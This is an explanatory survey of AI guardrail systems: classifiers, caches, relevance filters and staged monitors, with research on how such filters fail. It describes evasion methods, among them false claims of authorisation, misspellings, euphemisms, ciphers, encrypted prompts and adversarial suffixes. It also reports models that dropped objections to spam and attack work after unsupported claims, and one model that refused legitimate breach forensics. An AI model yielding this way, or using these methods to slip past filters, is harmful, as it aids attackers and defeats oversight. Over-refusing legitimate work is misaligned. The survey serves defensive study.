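# Attacks on the filters, caches and confidence scores of AI guardrail systems, and the defences against them

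## The parts of a guardrail system and the people who attack it

A guardrail system is the set of checks around a language model that can block, change or escalate a request, an answer or an action. Companies put them around chatbots, customer-service assistants, coding tools and agents (programs in which a language model plans and carries out a task using outside tools, such as a database or a payment service). Many of the checks are themselves machine-learning models, and attackers can look for their mistakes. Other components, such as a cache of earlier answers, exist to save money but also affect security.

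### One request, from arrival to log

A shop has a support assistant that can issue refunds, and a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken and asks for the money back.

The message may first reach a semantic cache, a store that returns an earlier answer when a new request is close enough in meaning. On a hit, the customer gets the stored text and the model never runs. On a miss, the request continues unchanged. A question about opening hours should hit, and the kettle message should miss. In the commercial product described in Zuplo's manual, *AI Gateway Semantic Cache Policy*, a hit returns immediately and skips the later checks on incoming requests, so Zuplo advises placing guardrails before the cache if they must inspect every request. The same cache fails open, meaning that it lets requests through when a lookup breaks. This only leads to an extra model call, whereas a safety classifier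 that failed open would let an unchecked request through.

The relevance filter comes next and decides whether the request fits the product's purpose. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* gives the example of a user who asks a business assistant for the height of the Empire State Building. The question is harmless, but the filter flags it as off topic. The kettle request passes, and so would a fraudulent refund request, because the filter checks for relevance, not harm.

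The input classifier checks each request for harm, labels it safe or unsafe, and passes on those it labels safe. At this stage, OpenAI's guide combines a small model trained to give the label with a general moderation service and fixed rules such as length limits and lists of forbidden terms. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes a guardrail service from Amazon's cloud division that tests the input against every configured policy in parallel. If the input violates any policy, the service discards the model's run and sends the user a prepared message.

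Some systems start the agent before the checks have finished. OpenAI's software kit for agents by default starts the agent and the checks together and interrupts the agent if a check fires. This hides the delay and has little downside for a chatbot. If an agent has a refund tool, the operator has to make sure that the tool cannot run before the checks finish.

Then the model reads the request, usually along with text the customer didn't write, such as the operator's instructions, the order record or a returns policy fetched from a database. Any of this text can contain an attack. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, a survey from 2026, therefore counts tool results and stored memory among the inputs that an agent's guardrails must check. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, the manual for an open library, describes separate checks for retrieved documents, the course of the conversation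 and tool calls, in addition to the usual checks on input and output.

The output classifier reads the draft answer and decides whether the customer sees it as written, with private details masked, or not at all. According to the 2026 survey, output checks are slower and more expensive than input checks because they have to wait for the answer and process more text. An exchange classifier reads the answer together with the request that prompted it, which helps when an answer looks harmless on its own.

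When the model proposes an action, an approval step determines whether it goes ahead. OpenAI suggests rating each tool as low, medium or high risk by whether it can change data, whether the change is reversible, what permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. A high rating triggers further checks or a human decision, so a large refund should not go through automatically, though a refund for a kettle might.

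The last part is the log. Cloudflare's *Guardrails* describes a service between an application and its model provider that can block content or flag it and let it through, and that logs flagged content for review. The log matters less than what it is used for. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) describes how flagged material goes to human reviewers, user appeals, and audits that look for bias and new weaknesses.

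Vendors place their checks at different points, and the differences leave gaps. Microsoft's Foundry cloud service offers four checkpoints: user input, tool call, tool response and output. A guardrail assigned to an agent fully overrides the one on the underlying model. In Microsoft's example, an agent's guardrail checks user input and final output for violence but not tool calls, so the data the agent sends to and receives from tools goes unscanned. An operator who checked only the model's settings would miss this gap.

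### Refusals, and the checks outside the model

A model can also decline a request by itself because its developer trained it to, and that behaviour is stored in the model's weights. A guardrail is a separate program, and the operator can replace or tighten it without retraining anything.

Guardrail checks and the model's own refusals overlap, which makes it easy to mistake one for the other. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026), a study of attacks on web applications that use a language model, gives the example of a check on database commands, which may add little if the model already refuses to write clearly destructive ones. But that refusal depends on the model, the provider, the context and the wording of the attack, and the study warns against treating it as a security guarantee. Ready-made guardrails also had gaps. Only one validator in Guardrails AI, a framework of such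 checks, applied directly to the attacks in the study, and it was for database commands.

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) makes a more useful distinction, between controls that make an estimate, such as classifiers, and fixed controls that apply whatever the model writes, such as a spending limit, a read-only database account or a list of permitted network addresses. The survey favours fixed controls wherever a security property can be expressed outside the model. The shop can, for example, cap refunds at the price of the order, so that no wording can produce a larger refund.

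The estimating checks come from three sources: open guard models, cloud moderation services and AI laboratories. Open guard models, such as Meta's Llama Guard, are trained to label text as safe or unsafe, and anyone can download their weights. Cloud moderation services rent out the same function, but their customers give up some control. AWS, for example, updates the models behind its filters automatically and recommends that customers keep testing, because a filter may have changed since they last tested it. Laboratories build classifiers to guard their own models. When one of these flags a request to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic sends the request to Opus 5, a model with less biological capability, so the user still gets an answer. Laboratories can also use linear probes, small classifiers that read the internal activations of the guarded model. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) point out in *SoK*,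 a review of guardrails against jailbreaks, that such methods need access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a closed model can't use them.

### The basic measures

Most filters produce a score, and the operator picks a threshold, the score above which the system blocks or escalates an item. If a filter scores from 0 to 1 and the threshold is 0.8, the system blocks or escalates a request that scores 0.85 but lets through one that scores 0.75.

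Recall is the share of harmful items that the filter catches, so a filter that catches 900 out of 1,000 harmful test requests has a recall of 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, so flagging 200 out of 10,000 gives a rate of 2%. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates but never reduces either, so a vendor who quotes only one tells readers very little about the filter. Anthropic openly accepts this trade-off by setting its classifiers to flag some requests that it knows are likely benign. It calls this a "safety margin" and made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

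A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to prevent. For example, a user might get working malware by claiming it is for coursework. A prompt injection is text from a user or a document that the model wrongly treats as an instruction from its operator. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* emphasizes that this text comes from an untrusted source. In the shop, the assistant might read a delivery note that says to refund ten times the price, and obey it.

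The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that reach their goal: 5 successes in 100 attempts is 5%. Wang and colleagues define success against a guarded model as two things happening together:

$$\text{Assess}(\mathcal{G}_R, X) = \text{allow} \;\wedge\; \text{JUDGE}(R, G) = \text{True}$$

Here $X$ is the prompt or answer that the guardrail $\mathcal{G}_R$ inspects, $R$ is the model's answer, $G$ is the attacker's harmful objective, and JUDGE is a classifier that decides whether $R$ meets $G$. They also report a "pass guardrail rate", the share of jailbreak attempts that the guardrail lets through, which is 100% minus recall on those attempts.

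The two rates can differ widely. If a filter passes 20 of 100 attempts and the model refuses 15 of those 20, the pass guardrail rate is 20% and the attack success rate is 5%. The drop from 20% to 5% comes from the model's refusals, so an operator who later switches to a more compliant model will lose that protection. JUDGE also makes errors, which directly affect the attack success rate.

Neither rate measures how widely a successful attack can be reused. A universal jailbreak, one strategy that works on most harmful questions in a field, does far more damage than a trick that works once. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 GPU to search automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. It says the model's safeguards aim to make malicious use at scale harder, which is a less ambitious goal than stopping every attempt and probably a more honest one.

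### What attackers want, and what they can see

An attacker's familiar goal is to get an unsafe answer, such as instructions for a weapon. With agents, the goal may be an unsafe action, such as a payment, a deleted file or an attack on someone else's server. If the system caches answers and reuses them for other users, an attacker can also try to get a wrong answer served to those users. Attackers may also want information, including personal data and the operator's hidden instructions.

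Lastly, an attacker may want the system to block legitimate users. Cisco Talos, the threat-intelligence group of the network company Cisco, described a harmful false positive during a breach at the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. The firm's main cloud model refused to analyse forensic data, which delayed the response. Talos blames the model's built-in guardrails for the refusal. An attacker who could cause such refusals on purpose could do similar harm without extracting any forbidden text.

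The difficulty of an attack depends on what the attacker can see. At the lowest level of access, the attacker sees only whether each attempt got through, and every attempt leaves a trace in the operator's log. An attacker who can also see scores learns how close a failed attempt came. Ordinary features can expose these scores. For example, Zuplo's cache returns the similarity score of each hit in a response header, which helps developers but also any attacker who reads it.

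At the highest level, the filter's weights are public. The attacker can run a private copy as often as hardware allows, calculate how each change in the text moves the score, and appear in the operator's log only when sending the finished attack. This can happen even if the company using the filter publishes nothing itself. Cloudflare's *Usage considerations* names Llama Guard 3 as the model behind its guardrails, so customers of that closed service rely on a filter that attackers can download. Keeping the filter secret would be a weak defence, and a test that assumes secrecy will overstate the system's security.

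### What the recovered logs show

Much of the research on attacks assumes a capable opponent. On 4 August 2026, Cisco Talos published an analysis of real attackers, based on prompt logs, instruction files and tools from machines running assistants such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. The attackers had exposed this material online by mistake, as Nick Biasini of Talos explained in the Axios article *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

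Talos found that most of the time the user simply claimed to have permission and the model complied, with no sophisticated encoding or elaborate tricks. Users said that they owned the target, or called the work a security contest or a bug bounty (a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws), and the models seldom asked for proof. Some spread a job over several sessions, which works against any check that judges each request alone. Others wrote a standing approval into the files that an assistant reads at the start of every session, so that they didn't have to repeat the claim. These methods needed only the lowest level of access.

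Models objected, but often too late or too weakly. One user building tools to flood websites with traffic already seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions. The model resisted firmly only after it had provided the basic functions. In a bulk-mail operation, the model correctly noted that the recipients had never signed up and called the plan close to phishing. It dropped the objection after the user made one unsupported claim about where the addresses came from, and it added a justification that the user had not offered. Another attacker, refused by one model, switched to an uncensored model that did the work, which no guardrail on the first product could have prevented.

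The approval step also did little to hinder a credential-theft operation. The operation's local permission file listed 121 command patterns approved in advance, so the assistant could run matching commands with little interruption. The target list had 9,180 hosts, and the collected files held data from 54.

Talos gives no count of attempts, so the attack success rate can't be calculated from the logs. The sample includes only attackers who left their files in the open, and more careful attackers may work differently. Talos also uses "guardrails" for both trained refusals and outside filters. Most of the resistance it describes comes from a model's replies in conversation, so the logs are better evidence about refusals than about separate classifiers.

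The models did not always comply, and they frequently required apparent novices to prove they were authorised. In one set of 64 sessions, the model refused to run an exploit against a live website without written permission, but in other sessions it accepted a short claim of ownership and went on to attack passwords.

Some of the people making these claims were telling the truth, and stricter refusals would block some of their work too. One workspace appeared to belong to a legitimate researcher in a real bug-bounty programme, and it contained a list of permitted targets and write-ups of more than 40 findings. Biasini acknowledged this problem but still advised companies, "Don't trust model guardrails." An honest researcher and a thief can send the same words, so a classifier that reads only the prompt can't tell them apart. A verified identity or a confirmed list of permitted targets could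 distinguish them, but the system has to get those from outside the prompt.

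## Choosing a safety classifier that holds up on altered inputs

Many harmful requests are recognisable by their wording, but attackers can change the wording and keep the meaning. A guard model that catches a plainly worded request may miss the same request with a few words misspelt. Published accuracy figures are a poor guide to how well a model handles such changes, because the usual tests contain few altered inputs.

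### From text to verdict

A guard model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The layers of a neural network then mix these lists, so "shot" ends up with different numbers in a sentence about photography than in one about a gun. The last step depends on the type of guard.

A small encoder condenses the whole text into one list of numbers, $h$. For each question $k$, such as whether the request is harmful, it multiplies $h$ by a trained matrix $W_k$ and picks the label with the highest result:

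$$\hat{y}^{(k)} = \arg\max\,(W_k h)$$

This takes one pass through the network, and the encoder can't produce anything except labels.

A fine-tuned language model, such as Llama Guard, is a general model trained further on labelled examples, and it outputs its verdict as text. Many of these guards accept a written policy along with the text to be checked, so an operator can change the rules without retraining. The probability the model assigns to the word for "unsafe" can serve as a score.

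Other guards reason first. They write out an argument $r$ about the text $x$ and only then give the verdict $y$, so the probability of the whole output is $P(r \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, r)$. Every token of the argument needs another pass through the network. If the argument has $T$ tokens, the reasoning guard has $|\theta|$ parameters and the encoder has $|\phi|$, the costs compare roughly as

$$\frac{\text{cost of reasoning guard}}{\text{cost of encoder}} \gtrsim (T+1)\cdot\frac{|\theta|}{|\phi|}$$

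The reasoning guard uses at least a hundred times as much compute per verdict, because it generates an argument of about a hundred tokens and its network is three times as large.

Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, tested whether writing out reasoning before the verdict improves accuracy. Na trained two versions of the same language model, with the same schedule, on 127,465 conversations that each had a verdict and a written argument for it. One version learned to write the argument and then the verdict, and the other learned to write only the verdict. Na compared them by F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful. Averaged over public tests of harmful requests, harmful answers and refusals, the version with reasoning scored 81.35 and the version without it scored 81.42.

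Na also trained a 395-million-parameter encoder, LeanGuard, on the same conversations. It scored 82.90, slightly above two published reasoning guards with about 1 billion parameters (82.05) and 3 billion parameters (82.50). LeanGuard also builds on a newer base model, so this comparison shows only that a small encoder can be good enough. The evidence about reasoning comes from the pair of models that differed only in reasoning.

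The arguments that the reasoning guard writes seem to have little influence on its verdicts. When Na had the guard write several arguments for each input and took a majority vote, the verdict changed on only 5.08% of inputs. The guard's internal confidence that a text was harmful was about the same early in the argument as at the end. Na concludes that the guard mostly justifies a verdict it has already reached.

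The difference was larger at a strict threshold. With the false positive rate held at 1%, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of harmful items and the reasoning guard caught 10.1%. The reasoning guard's scores cluster near 0 and 1, which makes it hard to rank the doubtful cases. Even LeanGuard missed more than half of the harmful items at this setting, which an average F1 above 80 does not show.

Na calls LeanGuard robust because it tolerates wrong labels in its training data. Flipping 30% of the labels lowered its score only from 83.04 to 80.56. Na did not test altered inputs, though a buyer could easily assume that "robust" covers them. Na also concedes that current benchmarks may be too easy to show a benefit from reasoning, and that reasoning might help with policies that have several interacting conditions. Written reasoning also gives a human reviewer something to audit. For a short, fixed policy,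 though, an encoder looks like the better starting point.

### Familiar prompts and new ones

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten public guard models on 1,445 prompts in 21 attack categories. About 1,300 prompts came from published collections. The study added 145 new ones, most of them harmful requests phrased in the language of business, research or security work. The table gives results, in per cent, for the nine models that have separate figures for public and new prompts.

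| Guard model | Harmful prompts blocked | Harmless prompts allowed | Accuracy on public prompts | Accuracy on new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 82.0 | 91.2 | 91.0 | 33.8 |
| WildGuard-7B | 78.0 | 91.8 | 87.1 | 41.5 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 77.1 | 88.0 | 84.8 | 46.9 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 44.9 | 94.3 | 66.2 | 27.6 |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 44.8 | 89.8 | 64.8 | 24.1 |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 57.6 | 64.1 | 60.9 | 51.0 |
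| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 49.9 | 65.7 | 56.2 | 49.7 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 32.2 | 95.9 | 57.5 | 29.7 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 21.8 | 97.3 | 51.1 | 24.8 |

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall accuracy, 85.3%, but its accuracy fell by 57.2 points on the new prompts. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost only 6.5 points. Young concludes that buyers should look at generalisation before overall accuracy.

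These falls need some correction because the two sets contain different proportions of harmless prompts. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless, but only 10 of the 145 new ones are. A guard that let everything through would score about 38% on the public set and 7% on the new set, a 31-point fall unrelated to generalisation. LlamaGuard-3-8B is close to this case. Its scores in the table imply that it blocked about 22% of the harmful public prompts and about 19% of the harmful new ones, so the different proportions explain nearly all of its 26-point fall.

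Qwen3Guard's drop remains after the correction. It blocked about 91% of the harmful public prompts but only about 30% of the harmful new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had a small gap, but it blocked only about half of the harmful prompts in each set, so the gap alone is not a good reason to choose it.

The table also weakens Young's finding that smaller guards beat larger ones from the same family. LlamaGuard-3-1B has higher overall accuracy than the 8B version, but it blocks over a third of harmless prompts, while the 8B version blocks under 3%. Much of the accuracy difference may come from how readily each model flags a prompt, because a guard that flags more prompts scores better on a test set made up mostly of harmful ones.

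The study also used only 145 new prompts, so the margin of error is about 8 points either way. The study's author wrote them with particular weaknesses in mind, and some of the published examples are questions an honest employee might ask, so letting them through is not obviously a mistake.

Young also found that Nemotron-Safety-8B and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B answered the harmful request instead of classifying it in 13.6% and 11.1% of responses, respectively. Accuracy figures don't show this failure. Young suspects that the models had reverted to behaving like the general assistants they were built on. An encoder can't fail in this way. An operator who uses a language model as a guard should accept only a valid label from it, never pass its text on to the user, and decide in advance whether a missing label blocks the request.

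### How a guard learns the wrong lesson

The simplest explanation for a large gap is contamination, meaning that the guard's training data included the test prompts or close copies of them. The guard can then recognise a prompt without assessing whether it is harmful. Young suspects contamination but can't prove it.

A guard can also learn the style of a collection without having seen any test prompts. Suppose all the harmful examples in the training data are long role-playing stories and all the harmless ones are office emails. The guard can get every label right by distinguishing stories from emails, and it will do just as well on test items from the same two collections, but it will label a harmful email as harmless.

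*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much worse classifiers perform on datasets they weren't trained on. Fomin combined 18 datasets containing about 105,000 texts, 47% of them malicious, and trained linear probes on the activations of the open model Llama-3.1-8B. The probes were scored by AUC, the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless text, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the training and test texts came from the same datasets, as is usual, the AUC was 0.996. When Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn and tested on it, the AUC fell to 0.912. On three other models, it fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points, where a point is 0.01 AUC.

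Accuracy fell far more than average on some datasets. It dropped from 94.5% to 69.1% on one that was half malicious and half harmless, but by barely a point on another. Probes on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of the attacks in a dataset of injections aimed at agents, while probes on a small Qwen model caught none of them. An operator can't predict from the average which of these cases their own traffic will resemble.

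A separate classifier used the model's internal features to identify which dataset a text came from with 96.6% accuracy. Six of the datasets contained only attacks and five contained only harmless text, so for those eleven the source alone determines the label.

Fomin tried seven standard remedies, including reweighting the examples and deleting the features that identify a dataset. The best gained 0.7 points and the worst lost 1.75. Deleting the dataset-identifying features made the probe worse, apparently because they overlap with the signs of an attack. But switching off the 14 most suspicious features on their own barely changed the AUC, so Fomin does not conclude that these shortcuts cause the gap.

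Fomin also tested finished products on the same texts. Llama Guard caught 97.4% of plain harmful requests but only 28.9% of jailbreaks and 27.4% of prompt injections planted in outside material such as documents. An LLM judge, a general model instructed to give a verdict, caught between 11% and 93% of the planted injections, depending on how Fomin worded its instructions. The wording that reached 93% also flagged 18.9% of harmless texts. Operators should therefore retest the judge whenever they change its instructions.

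### What small alterations do

In *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, Bassani and Sanchez (2025) altered each of 100 plainly unsafe prompts in several ways and gave them to 13 guard models and to a general model with two different sets of instructions. They did the same with 100 safe prompts to check whether the models also flagged harmless text when it was altered.

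Llama Guard 3 8B, the most downloaded guard at the time, missed 1 of the 100 unsafe prompts in their original form. It missed 20 when the attacker could pick the most effective misspelling for each prompt, about 30 when the attacker could pick the best way to disguise the key words, and 32 when the researchers rewrote the requests with euphemisms and hints. None of these attacks needs special access, although picking the best alteration means trying several.

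IBM's four Granite Guardian models did much better on harmful prompts, missing at most 5 of the 100 misspelt ones. But they also flagged between 7% and 62% of misspelt safe prompts, depending on the model and the kind of typo, while most of the other guards flagged almost none. When the key words were disguised in certain ways, the Granite models flagged over 90% of the safe prompts. They seem to have learned to treat odd spelling itself as a sign of harm. In a real product, these false alarms would affect people who type badly, write in a second language or have dyslexia.

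Other results suggest that some guards memorise known attacks. Several guards, including the Granite models, caught nearly every unsafe request inside one well-known published jailbreak, but some of the Granite models also flagged every safe request placed inside it. When Bassani and Sanchez reworded the jailbreak but kept its logic, the smallest Granite model went from missing none of the 100 unsafe prompts to missing 98. As Fomin's account of learned style would predict, the guard had learned to recognise the jailbreak's wording rather than the request inside it.

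An attacker with a copy of a guard's weights can also use a computer search to find a meaningless addition to a prompt that flips the guard's verdict. The weights of all the guards tested are public. A single added token flipped the verdict 44.5% of the time on average, and slightly longer additions did so at least 81% of the time for every guard.

The study used only 100 prompts, all very explicit and in English, and the researchers warn against reading a good score as proof of general robustness. Even when a prompt gets past the guard, the model behind it may not answer.

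### When the filter and the model read different things

Many of these failures have a common cause. The filter gives a verdict on one text, and the model acts on something else.

Differences in how classifiers handle altered inputs can start with tokenisation. Two models with different vocabularies split the same sentence in different places, and a misspelling can turn one familiar token into several rare ones. A large model has been trained on enough misspelled text to recover the word, but a small guard trained mainly on clean text may not be able to.

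LeanGuard can match a reasoning guard on benchmarks while processing at most 512 tokens, a few hundred words, because most benchmark items are short or have their decisive content near the start. Real documents may be long and have that content further in, and a model that accepts a whole contract will act on pages the filter never checked.

Young cites research in which guards did consistently worse outside English, but Young, like Bassani and Sanchez, tested only English. If a model answers in forty languages and its guard was trained in five, the other thirty-five are weakly guarded, and none of these results help an operator estimate how much worse the guard will do in them.

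A filter may also lack context. Llama Guard and Prompt Guard 2 accept only conversational text, so they cannot represent descriptions of the tools an agent can call, and Fomin could not test them on attacks against agents. For example, an instruction in a document to send a file to a certain address is hard to judge without knowing that the agent has an email tool.

The widest difference is that general language models can often read text in a simple cipher and guard models mostly can't. When the attacker could choose among a few well-known ciphers, 12 of the 15 systems that Bassani and Sanchez tested missed all 100 unsafe prompts. Some guards flagged nearly everything in a given cipher, safe or unsafe, and others passed nearly everything, so the verdict had little to do with the content. In August 2026, researchers got malicious instructions past the guardrails of Grok and Gemini by keeping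 the instructions encrypted until after the scan (Townsend, 2026, *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini*).

### Defences and what they cost

The easiest defence is to normalise the text, which means putting it into a standard form before the scan, for example by correcting spelling and replacing lookalike characters. Bassani and Sanchez suggest that cleaning the input may help with typos, but they did not test it. Normalising does nothing against euphemisms, and it can damage program code, names and text in other languages. It also creates a new mismatch if the filter scans the cleaned text but the model still receives the original. It is safer to send the model the same cleaned text or, where that would spoil the request, to scan both versions.

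A more thorough defence is to scan what the model will actually process: the full assembled input, with the conversation so far, the retrieved documents, the tool results and the descriptions of the tools. Long inputs have to go through in pieces, and the false alarms add up. If a guard wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces and a document has 20 pieces, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 18\%$$

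if the errors are independent. An operator who splits documents therefore needs a stricter threshold for each piece, and that lowers recall.

Scanning the input can't help when the model itself does the decoding, because the readable instruction never exists outside the model. That leaves the answer and the model's internal activations to check. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) points out that outside guards need a separate pass for each check and have no access to the model's internal state. Exchange classifiers and linear probes, covered in the next section, each address part of this problem. A cruder option is to refuse any input the filter can't decode. This would block almost no legitimate requests to a shop's support assistant, but it would block many to a coding assistant, which routinely handles encoded data.

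The third defence is to train the guard on many kinds of attack. The Granite models' training data included attacks, and the models caught more altered unsafe prompts than their rivals but also flagged far more altered safe ones. The obvious correction is to add harmless examples altered in the same ways, so that odd spelling no longer predicts the label. Bassani and Sanchez recommend more varied training data and extensive testing by people who try to break the guard. They wrote their euphemistic prompts by hand because automatic methods often changed the meaning, so this kind of data is slow to make.

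A small encoder is at least easy to retrain. LeanGuard still scored 81.43 with a quarter of the training data, so an operator could add new attacks regularly. Fomin's results suggest that the operator can check whether the new data helped by leaving a whole source of attacks out of training and testing on that source. Even a good result covers only existing attacks. Adaptive attacks, which attackers design with knowledge of the defence, need separate testing, which a later section covers.

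### Why a weak filter cannot catch everything

Better training can narrow the gap between a filter and its model, but *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) argues that it can't close the gap in every case if the filter is much weaker than the model. A revised version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), appeared at a leading machine-learning conference.

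The argument uses a time-lock puzzle, a cryptographic tool from 1996. A puzzle of this kind is quick to make but takes a set amount of time to solve. The classic version asks for the value of

$$f(n, r) = r^{(2^t)} \bmod n$$

where $n$ is the product of two large secret primes, $r$ is a random number and $t$ sets the difficulty. Someone who knows the primes has a shortcut and gets the answer quickly. As far as cryptographers know, everyone else has to square a number $t$ times in a row, and extra computers don't help because each step needs the result of the one before.

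Now suppose that a harmful request is locked behind such a puzzle, inside a prompt that looks ordinary. A model with enough time can solve the puzzle and read the request. A filter that has to answer much sooner can't, and Ball and colleagues prove that it can't even tell that there is a puzzle. Let $G$ be a source of innocent prompts, $G'$ the attacker's source and $F$ the filter. For every filter that runs significantly faster than the model,

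$$\Big|\Pr_{z \sim G'}[F \text{ blocks } z] - \Pr_{z \sim G}[F \text{ blocks } z]\Big| \le \varepsilon$$

with $\varepsilon$ close to zero. The first probability is the filter's recall on these attacks and the second is its false positive rate. A filter that blocks 1% of innocent prompts would therefore catch about 1% of the attacks, no better than blocking at random.

The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved, and that innocent prompts are varied enough to hide something in. It also assumes that the filter lets nearly all innocent prompts through, runs much faster than the model, and works without access to the model's weights. The assumption about speed is realistic. Ball and colleagues note that Llama Guard 4 has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the models that companies put behind such guards.

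The theorem's weakest point is that its proof relies on a model built for the purpose, with a special mode that finds and solves the puzzle. The researchers concede in the 2025 version that this model's behaviour may be "contrived". They reply that an outside filter has to work for any model, including one that nobody has inspected, and that artificial weaknesses in cryptography have often turned into real attacks. That is a fair answer for a regulator who has to filter an unknown model, but the theorem is less worrying for a company that knows its own model well. The theorem does not give an attack success rate for any product on sale.

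A second theorem, about output filters, holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. But it assumes that the harm appears only after someone downstream does still more work on the answer, and many harmful answers are much easier to recognise.

Ball and colleagues conclude that filtering needs computing power comparable to the model's and access to its internals. The proof shows that external filters with less computing power than the model fail in the worst case, but not that a filter with comparable power and internal access would succeed. Still, it gives operators a reason to examine the model's activations and to limit how much hidden computation the model can do on an input before the result is checked.

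*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) identifies a different limit, which no amount of computing power removes. If a model could produce any text, a guard can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one exactly when the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can always settle whether a text breaks it. A perfect guard requires a decidable policy because the guard would itself be that algorithm. A ban on a list of phrases is decidable, but a ban on every program that would ever do something harmful when run is not, and any guard for that second policy must misjudge infinitely many texts.

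Infinitely many errors can still be rare in practice, and Amer and colleagues stress that their result sets no minimum for the average error. A monitor that sees every action of a running program and can stop any of them can still perfectly enforce a ban on a fixed list of actions. The shop's refund cap is a rule of this kind.

They advise against requirements of the form "never output X" for policies about meaning or effect. A requirement should specify a tolerated error rate, the kind of use it covers and the assumed attacker. The shop might ask for a filter that catches 80% of fraudulent refund requests, including misspelt and translated ones, from customers who can't see its scores. It might also require that the filter flag at most 1% of honest requests with the same spelling mistakes.

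## Screening in stages, from relevance filter to final check

Running the most accurate check on every message would take too much compute for a product with millions of users. Large systems therefore screen in stages. A fast filter checks every message and sends a small share to a slower, more accurate one. The first filter is often a relevance filter, which classifies text only by topic.

### What relevance filters are for

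The usual relevance filter turns each text into a list of numbers, known as an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then compares two embeddings $a$ and $b$ by the angle between them:

$$\text{similarity}(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

A result near 1 means the texts are close in meaning, and a result near 0 means they are largely unrelated. An operator can also train a small classifier on labelled examples or prompt a language model to make the decision.

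The shop from the first section can use such a filter to keep its assistant on topic. The filter compares each message with descriptions of orders, deliveries and returns, and the customer gets a standard reply if none is similar enough. This also stops most requests for malware, because they are unrelated to the shop's business. The filter needs the conversation as well as the latest message, because a message like "and the blue one?" has no topic by itself.

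Relevance scores also determine which documents reach the model. Suppose the shop has 5,000 help pages and the model's input has room for five. The system computes every page's embedding in advance, so it can find the 50 closest to a question almost instantly. A slower model, called a reranker, then reads the question together with each of those 50 pages and picks the best five. Reading both texts at once makes the reranker more accurate than the embedding search, but running it on every page would take 100 times as much work. Because it runs on only 50 pages, it can't recover the right page if the embedding search missed it.

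Research from 2025 found that text inserted into a document can mislead relevance scoring. The most dependable defence is to control who can add or edit documents. A shop that retrieves only its own help pages faces little risk, but one that also retrieves customer reviews lets strangers write part of the model's input. Scoring short passages instead of whole documents also helps, because the surrounding relevant text no longer raises the score of an unrelated insertion. Operators can also train the scorer to give doctored documents lower scores, but it may then do the same to legitimate pages that repeat customers' questions word for word, such as FAQs. A guard model should still scan the chosen passages, whatever their scores.

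For security, the most important use of a relevance filter is to decide which traffic gets a closer look. The filter flags messages on dangerous subjects for further inspection instead of refusing them. A false alarm only uses some computing time, so the operator can let the filter flag generously. A miss is much more serious because the message skips that inspection.

### OpenAI's two-step monitor

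OpenAI screens for biological and chemical misuse in this way, and uses the same design for cyberattacks. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes two steps that cover all conversations. First, fast classifiers, some of them based on the model's internal activations, check whether the content concerns a monitored subject. If any classifier finds a match, the content goes to the second step, where a language model trained to reason about safety decides which category of OpenAI's list of threats the answer falls into, if any. The system blocks answers in the high-risk categories.

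The first step checks the subject of a request, not its intent, so it can send a student's question about how viruses spread to the second step along with a request for help with a weapon. A small model can do this because recognising a subject is easier than recognising harm. The drawback is that the first step also sends on much of biologists' ordinary work.

Using several classifiers in the first step raises its recall. If one catches 90% of the relevant content, another catches 80%, and their misses are independent, together they miss

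$$0.10 \times 0.20 = 0.02$$

or 2%. Their false alarms add up as well. Two classifiers that each flag 5% of unrelated traffic will together flag almost 10%. That would be intolerable if every flag meant a refusal, but it is affordable when a flag only leads to a second look.

Different checks' misses are rarely independent, because checks trained on the same examples tend to fail on the same inputs. OpenAI tries to reduce this overlap by training the model's refusals separately from its classifiers.

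For some higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that monitor the model's activations while it writes. If the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system stops sending text to the user until a separate check has examined it. The answer then either resumes or ends. Activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI has to retrain and retune these classifiers for each one.

The monitor also restricts some help with dual-use laboratory work, which has legitimate purposes but could also contribute to a weapon. Eligible life-science organisations can join an access programme that allows narrowly defined help of this kind while monitoring continues.

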